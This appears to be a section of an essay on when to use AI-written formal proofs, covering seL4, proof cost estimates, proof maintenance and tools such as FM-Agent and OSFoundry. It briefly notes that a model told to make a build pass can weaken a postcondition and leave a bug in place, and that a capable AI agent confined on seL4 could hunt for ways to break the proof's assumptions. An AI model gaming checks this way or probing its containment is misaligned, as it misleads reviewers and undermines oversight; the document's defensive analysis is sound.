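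Supporters have good replies to parts of this. Dalrymple and colleagues accept an inexact model. It can allow for every outcome within a wide range, which makes δ smaller but also forbids some harmless actions. Similarly, the set of touched addresses in the work on timing channels covers everything the processor might do, so nobody has to predict what it will do. The system can also watch for observations that contradict the model and switch to a simpler, safer mode. *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) stresses narrow applications, where an adequate model is much easier to build than a model of the world. Engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and reactors, with safety margins.

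These replies work for a system like a power grid or the infusion pump, where people understand the physics and a safe fallback exists. They work less well for a general-purpose agent that writes to people and runs code on the internet. A range wide enough to include everything people might do with the agent's messages would forbid nearly all of those messages, and by the time an observation contradicts the model, the harm may be done. Tegmark and Omohundro were right that AI would quickly learn to write difficult proofs, which many people doubted in 2023. That progress doesn't help much with the world model, so the case for proof as the *only* path remains weak.

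Proving the surrounding software correct is still worthwhile. If an AI agent runs on seL4 without a capability for some file, it can't change that file, however capable it is, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Those assumptions can fail by chance, as when radiation flips a bit, but a capable agent could also search for a way to break them, such as the one cache operation that crashes the kernel. Anthropic's reports to the seL4 maintainers show that AI can help find flaws in the parts without a proof. Past failure rates are therefore a poor guide to δ when the untrusted program is itself a strong attacker. The engineers need to remove assumptions, for example by verifying the boot code and drivers, and to keep the agent's permitted channels few and simple enough for someone to examine what passes through them.

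## Deciding where to use model-written proofs

A team that can get a proof written in weeks still has to decide whether it wants one. The decision depends on whether there is a property worth proving, whether a semantics exists for the language or machine, who will review the specification, what the proof will cost to produce and maintain, and whether weaker evidence would be enough. Asking these questions in order saves work, because a bad answer to an early one makes the later ones irrelevant.

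### A property worth proving

Keles compares software to a car. An engineer can state exactly what the engine must do, but no formula describes a good seat. Databases and kernels are like the engine, while a user interface is like the seat. One can prove particular facts about a user interface, but there is no general sense in which it is correct.

Some properties are easy to state but not worth the effort of proving. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds on seL4, argues that security is a matter of economics, and that the aim is to make attacks so expensive that attackers go elsewhere. By that measure, a proof is most valuable where an attacker could gain a lot from one flaw and the owner can't fix it quickly. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* gives examples where fixes are slow: medical devices whose updates are regulated,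 military hardware that has to work with other vendors' equipment, and systems that can't stop for a patch.

Shared AI servers are a newer candidate. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project to build and prove software that runs language models for many customers at once. Different customers' queries may share a graphics processor, so an isolation failure could expose one customer's data to another. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance, on the grounds that proving even just the parts of a system that can be formally defined leaves an AI agent fewer ways to exploit it.

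### A semantics and a reviewer

Researchers have already written the mathematical definitions that a proof needs, at least for large parts of C, Rust and the common processors. Coverage is worse for other languages, such as COBOL, which banks and governments still depend on. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 1990s attempt to define COBOL that, by its own account, covered 40% of the language. Each vendor's extensions would also need their own definitions. A team using such a language has to write the definitions, test them against the real compiler and add them to the trusted base, which is a research project in itself.

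Iris is a framework for reasoning about concurrent systems, and Claude re-proved its whole core. The same essay therefore goes too far when it says that concurrent systems, such as multicore seL4, lack even the frameworks for reasoning about them. But a team whose kernel runs on several cores can still expect much less help from existing work.

A named reviewer should agree to do the job before any proving starts. Keles doubts that enough such people exist. He guesses that AI has multiplied the world's software by ten and its "formally verified" software by a thousand. He also thinks that proofs are harder to review than tests. Anyone can rerun a failed test to confirm that the program goes wrong on some input, but a proof covers all inputs, and one mistake in a definition or in the model of the machine can undermine it. Keles points out that even proofs about compiled programs rely on large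 models of the processor and of Linux.

If nobody on a team can read the specification, that is a reason not to start using model-written proofs. It is a weaker reason to rely on tests. A bug report is easy to review, but someone deciding whether to release a program usually has a clean test run, which covers only the inputs somebody tried. A team can also ask for evidence about its proof that a non-specialist can check, such as a list of old bugs that the specification rejects.

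Keles's advice to speak of "X properties of Y" also helps at this stage. If the team can't state X, Y and the assumptions in a sentence or two, it isn't ready to commission a proof.

### The cost of making the proof

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* turns the quadratic rule of thumb from the seL4 studies into a formula. If a reference project with L lines of code took P person-years, a project with n lines would take

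E(n) = P · (n / L)²

Verifying seL4's 10,000 lines took 20 person-years. At 100,000 lines, a program ten times as long would take a hundred times the effort, or 2,000 person-years, which would fall to 200 if AI made the work ten times faster. The essay therefore recommends small, widely used programs, such as the compression library zlib (55,000 lines) and Firecracker, Amazon's virtual machine monitor (50,000 lines).

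The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has called for a much larger effort to verify compilers, the Linux kernel and the major chips. Linux has about 40 million lines of code, so by the formula, verifying it would take 320 million person-years. A thousandfold speed-up would still leave 320,000 person-years of work.

That number is not a forecast. It extrapolates from projects of roughly seL4's size to one 4,000 times larger, and it treats Linux as one tightly connected program, though much of it consists of drivers that barely interact. The essay's expected speed-up of three to ten times over the next few years also looks low beside the CertiRocq proof, which a model finished in days. Finally, the formula describes full functional correctness, but much can be achieved by proving a narrower property, as the no-crash proofs for 123 libraries show.

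Irving's targets also differ in how easily they can be specified. The natural specification for a compiler is that its output should mean the same as its input, and CompCert has met such a specification for years. For a chip, the specification is the official description of its instructions, and proving that the chip follows it would remove one of the assumptions beneath every theorem about software. Linux as a whole has no specification of correctness, but it is possible to specify that a particular file system never writes outside its own memory, and somebody could start proving that now.

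### What a code change does to a proof

A press release from BAE Systems, one of DARPA's contractors, says that proofs have to be rewritten at every change to the code or specification. This is an exaggeration. The checker has to run again, but most proofs usually survive, and how many break depends on the change. Here again is the small program from the search example:

{x ≤ 10}  if x < 10 then x := x + 1  {x ≤ 10}

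Suppose a programmer edits it in one of these ways:

| New code | Is the triple still true? | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| if x ≤ 9 then x := x + 1 | Yes | Mend any proof step that mentions x < 10 |
| if x < max then x := x + 1 | Only if max ≤ 10 | Add that condition, then prove that all code touching max preserves it |
| if x < 10 then x := x + 2 | No, because 9 becomes 11 | Correct the code, or weaken the postcondition and recheck every proof that used it |

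Rewriting the test as x ≤ 9 does not change the program's behaviour, and repairing the proof is routine work that suits a model well.

The variable max adds a lot of upkeep because the condition max ≤ 10 is a new invariant that every operation in the program must now preserve, including operations that have nothing to do with x. This is why the small change that added reply capabilities to seL4 needed so much proof repair.

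If a change makes the code add 2 instead of 1, the proof correctly fails because the change is a bug. But a model told to get the build passing can easily do so by weakening the postcondition to x ≤ 11, which leaves the bug in place. The comparison of statements and definitions therefore has to run after every change, and the reviewer has to check any deliberate change to them. Maintaining the proofs takes reviewers' time as well as computing time.

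It is harder to say how well models do this work. The SeVerus results are encouraging, because agents did much better when most of the surrounding lemmas were still there, as they usually are after a small edit. In the 2025 Galois experiment, however, the agent often got stuck after a change to a basic definition. Models have improved since then, but such changes are still the hard case.

A team that already has some proofs can measure this by taking the past year's changes that broke a proof, giving the agent the old proof and the new code for each, and comparing the result with what its engineers did. The same test would work for seL4 because l4v's public history holds years of such changes.

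### PROVERS and the ordinary engineer

DARPA is funding tools to reduce the work of maintaining proofs. Its *Proof Engineering, Adaptation, Repair, and Learning for Software* describes an earlier project whose goal was for proof maintenance to take about as much effort as software maintenance, with moderate code changes needing only moderate, automatic repairs. Adding reply capabilities to seL4 took far more proof work than that goal allows.

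Its successor is PROVERS, short for Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems. According to DARPA's *PROVERS*, the programme runs for 42 months in three phases and is aimed at software developers and systems engineers who are not experts in formal methods. The tools should guide them towards designs that are easy to prove, reduce the work of repairing proofs, and fit into their existing process. One team attacks the results as an adversary would, and a separate research centre measures them. Proofcraft's port of the mixed-criticality proof to 64-bit Arm is also part of PROVERS.

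*Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) shows what this might look like for an engineer. The paper comes from Collins Aerospace, which leads one of the PROVERS teams, and its example is the temperature controller of an infant incubator. An agent reads the English requirements, writes a formal contract for each, writes the code, runs the verifier and uses the error messages to make repairs, up to a fixed limit.

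Given only the requirement files, Codex worked for over 33 minutes and read about 19 million tokens without finishing a single contract block. It then received a set of reusable rules drawn from contracts that had already passed, and produced more than 40 contracts from 37 pages of documentation. One rule covers sentences of the form "if this condition holds, the output shall be this value" and gives the matching formal clause. In a second experiment, Codex wrote the controller's code, repaired about 17 type errors and passed every check in under 20 minutes.

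The controller served as both the model example and the benchmark, so the rules may fit it better than another device. The agent was also repairing its own recent mistakes, which is easier than repairing an old proof after a design change. The gain is still large, and the method suits an ordinary engineering office because people can read and correct the rules. The team plans to try it next with Rust code on seL4.

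### Maintain a huge proof or make a new one?

Nobody is going to repair the 630,000-line cJSON proof by hand. An agent can either repair it after each change or discard it and write a new one. With the second approach, developers keep only the theorem and its definitions, and the proof becomes a build output, like the binary. This doesn't reduce assurance, because the new proof must also pass the checker. Each new proof should cost less as models get cheaper.

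If a new proof takes weeks, as the Signal proof did, and a dangerous flaw needs fixing today, the team has to release the fix without a proof. This is usually the right decision, provided the release notes record which version the theorem covers.

A failed attempt to write a proof from scratch is also hard to interpret, because the code may be wrong or the agent may have missed a proof that another run might find. When an engineer repairs an existing proof instead, the lemma that breaks shows which part of the design changed. An organisation that discards its invariants with every release also loses its best record of why the program works.

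A compromise is for people to read and maintain the statements of the invariants and main lemmas, while the agent regenerates everything between them. This keeps the part that SeVerus found most useful to agents and limits how much people have to read. The largest machine-written proofs date only from autumn 2026, so it will take several years of releases to find out whether this works better than starting afresh.

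### What weaker evidence can do

FM-Agent, from April 2026, borrows the structure of a proof without the checker. As Ding, Wang and Chen (2026), in *FM-AGENT*, explain, a language model does the reasoning in English:

1. It writes a precondition and postcondition for each function, starting from the program's entry points and relying heavily on what each function's callers need from it.
2. It goes through the function's code block by block, writing down what holds after each one.
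3. If the final condition doesn't imply the postcondition, it records a suspected bug.
4. It makes up to ten attempts at a test of the whole program that triggers the bug, and reports the bug only if one succeeds.

Basing specifications on callers matters because a function's code doesn't reliably show what the function is meant to do. In a C compiler written by Claude Code, one function recognises the language's keywords. To save time, it first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 characters, so it misses the keyword `nullptr`. A specification based on the function's code copied the mistake, but one based on its callers required the function to recognise every C keyword, which exposed the bug.

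Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on four systems written by coding agents, totaling 277,000 lines. In about two days, using 3.4 billion tokens, it found 522 new bugs, 339 of them in the compiler. A simpler version, which took its specifications from the code and asked the model directly whether the code met them, found only 57 in the compiler. Because it differed from FM-Agent in both respects, the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more.

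These bugs come with tests that developers can run, which is the kind of evidence Keles prefers. The bugs are less certain where no reference program exists, because the expected result then comes from the model-written specification. FM-Agent gives little assurance about functions in which it finds no bugs. In a preliminary experiment, the model predicted a function's output correctly in 438 of 444 cases, or 98.6%. If every step of an argument were that reliable and errors were independent, a 50-step argument would be sound only about half the time. Ding and colleagues say that the method isn't sound, and it doesn't handle concurrent code.

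In principle, FM-Agent copes well with change. After an edit, it rechecks a function if its code or specification changed, or if it calls a function whose specification changed. The published evaluation doesn't test this rechecking.

*OSFoundry* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) generates code from a specification written in structured English. The specification records what each module does, what it assumes about other modules, and which locks protect shared data. From about 8,000 lines of specification, agents generated 13,000 lines of C for a small operating system modelled on xv6, a teaching system. The operating system started up and passed all 70 functional tests.

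The evaluation also included 11 recent bug fixes from Linux. OSFoundry got nine right, including all five that Codex got right with the same GPT-5.5 model. If the two systems were equally good, the four tasks on which they differed would still all favor the same system about one time in eight, so the result is promising but not conclusive. Where a task had no test of its own, another language model judged the answer.

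A machine-checked proof would not have caught one of the two failures. The fix for the NTFS file system had to require that a name begin immediately after a fixed header. OSFoundry worked out only that the name must begin somewhere inside the record. That weaker rule prevents a stray memory access but lets the system read the name from the wrong place, and a proof of it would have succeeded.

Automatic patching costs less than any of this. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports the results of a 2025 contest between systems that find and fix flaws. In the final, the systems found 54 of 70 known vulnerabilities and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average and costing about $152 per successful task. Today's models would do better. Automatic patching may provide enough evidence for a program whose failures are annoying but not dangerous.

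Sometimes a regulator decides what evidence counts. In another seL4 Summit abstract, Andronick reports on the draft European standard for operating systems under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027. The draft originally didn't mention formal verification, so the maker of a proved kernel would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors. The drafters have since accepted three additions from her that name formal verification as a way to establish functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality. The standard wasn't final when she wrote.

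### Can proof end the cycle of patching?

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that finding bugs faster won't be enough to protect software. Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox, more than in the previous 15 months combined. But attackers can use similar models, and they need only one bug that the defenders missed. Galois therefore wants to prove critical components correct. The British research agency ARIA makes much the same case in its *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026), which favours removing whole classes of flaw over fixing flaws one at a time.

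The imbalance between attack and defence matters less for code that doesn't change, because such code contains a finite number of bugs and every fix leaves fewer. Code that changes every day keeps acquiring new bugs, and its proofs keep breaking too. In either case, defenders can't know from patching alone when they have finished, whereas a proof can establish that a stated piece of code is free of a stated class of flaw.

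"The last patch" is too strong a claim, since verified configurations of seL4 received fixes in July 2026. Galois sells formal verification and has an interest in making it. Its argument is most convincing for devices that are hard to patch.

### A small isolation kernel

Suppose a company makes railway signalling controllers. Its own kernel, which is 5,000 lines of C and runs on a single-core 64-bit Arm processor, isolates the control program from the network software. The company releases two versions a year, and the controllers stay in service for twenty years.

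It should first consider replacing its kernel with seL4, which already has proofs for that architecture. Moving the control program to seL4 would probably take less work than proving a new kernel.

If it can't switch, the case for a proof is still good. The property to prove, that the network software can't change the control program's memory, is easy to state. Formal models of C and Arm are available, and two engineers who know the kernel but didn't write the specification can review it. The formula gives 5 person-years without AI. Agents should reduce that considerably, though they won't shorten the review by the same proportion. With two releases a year, there would be time to regenerate the proof even if that took a month. Testing is a poor substitute because a single stray write can break the isolation, and equipment beside a railway line is slow to update.

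The company should run a trial before committing the whole budget. In the trial, the agent would prove one system call from the specification down to the C code, then update the proof for a code change taken from the kernel's history. If the agent needs an expert's help with every invariant, the company will have to raise its estimate. The boot code, assembly and hardware set-up will need separate tests regardless of the result.

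### A large application that changes every day

A medical records application has 800,000 lines of code in several languages, and its developers make dozens of changes a day. The formula gives 128,000 person-years, or 1,280 with a hundredfold speed-up. Much of the program is screens and forms, which nobody could fully specify. The company shouldn't try to prove the application correct.

The company could still prove the code that decides whether a user may open a record. Suppose this code is 2,000 lines long and changes a few times a year. Its main property fits in one sentence: nobody can read a record from a clinic where they have no role. The company could rewrite this code in Rust and have an agent prove it with Verus, while someone who knows the privacy rules reviews the contract and a set of forbidden cases. The theorem wouldn't cover requests that bypass this code, so the database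 would have to block every other route to the records.

The developers test everything else on each change, fuzz the code that reads uploaded files, and regularly search for bugs with something like FM-Agent. Since FM-Agent doesn't handle concurrency, they also need tests in which many users edit the same record at once. If the access rules start changing every week, reviewing the contract will take longer than proving it, and the company would do better to simplify the rules than to add more proofs.
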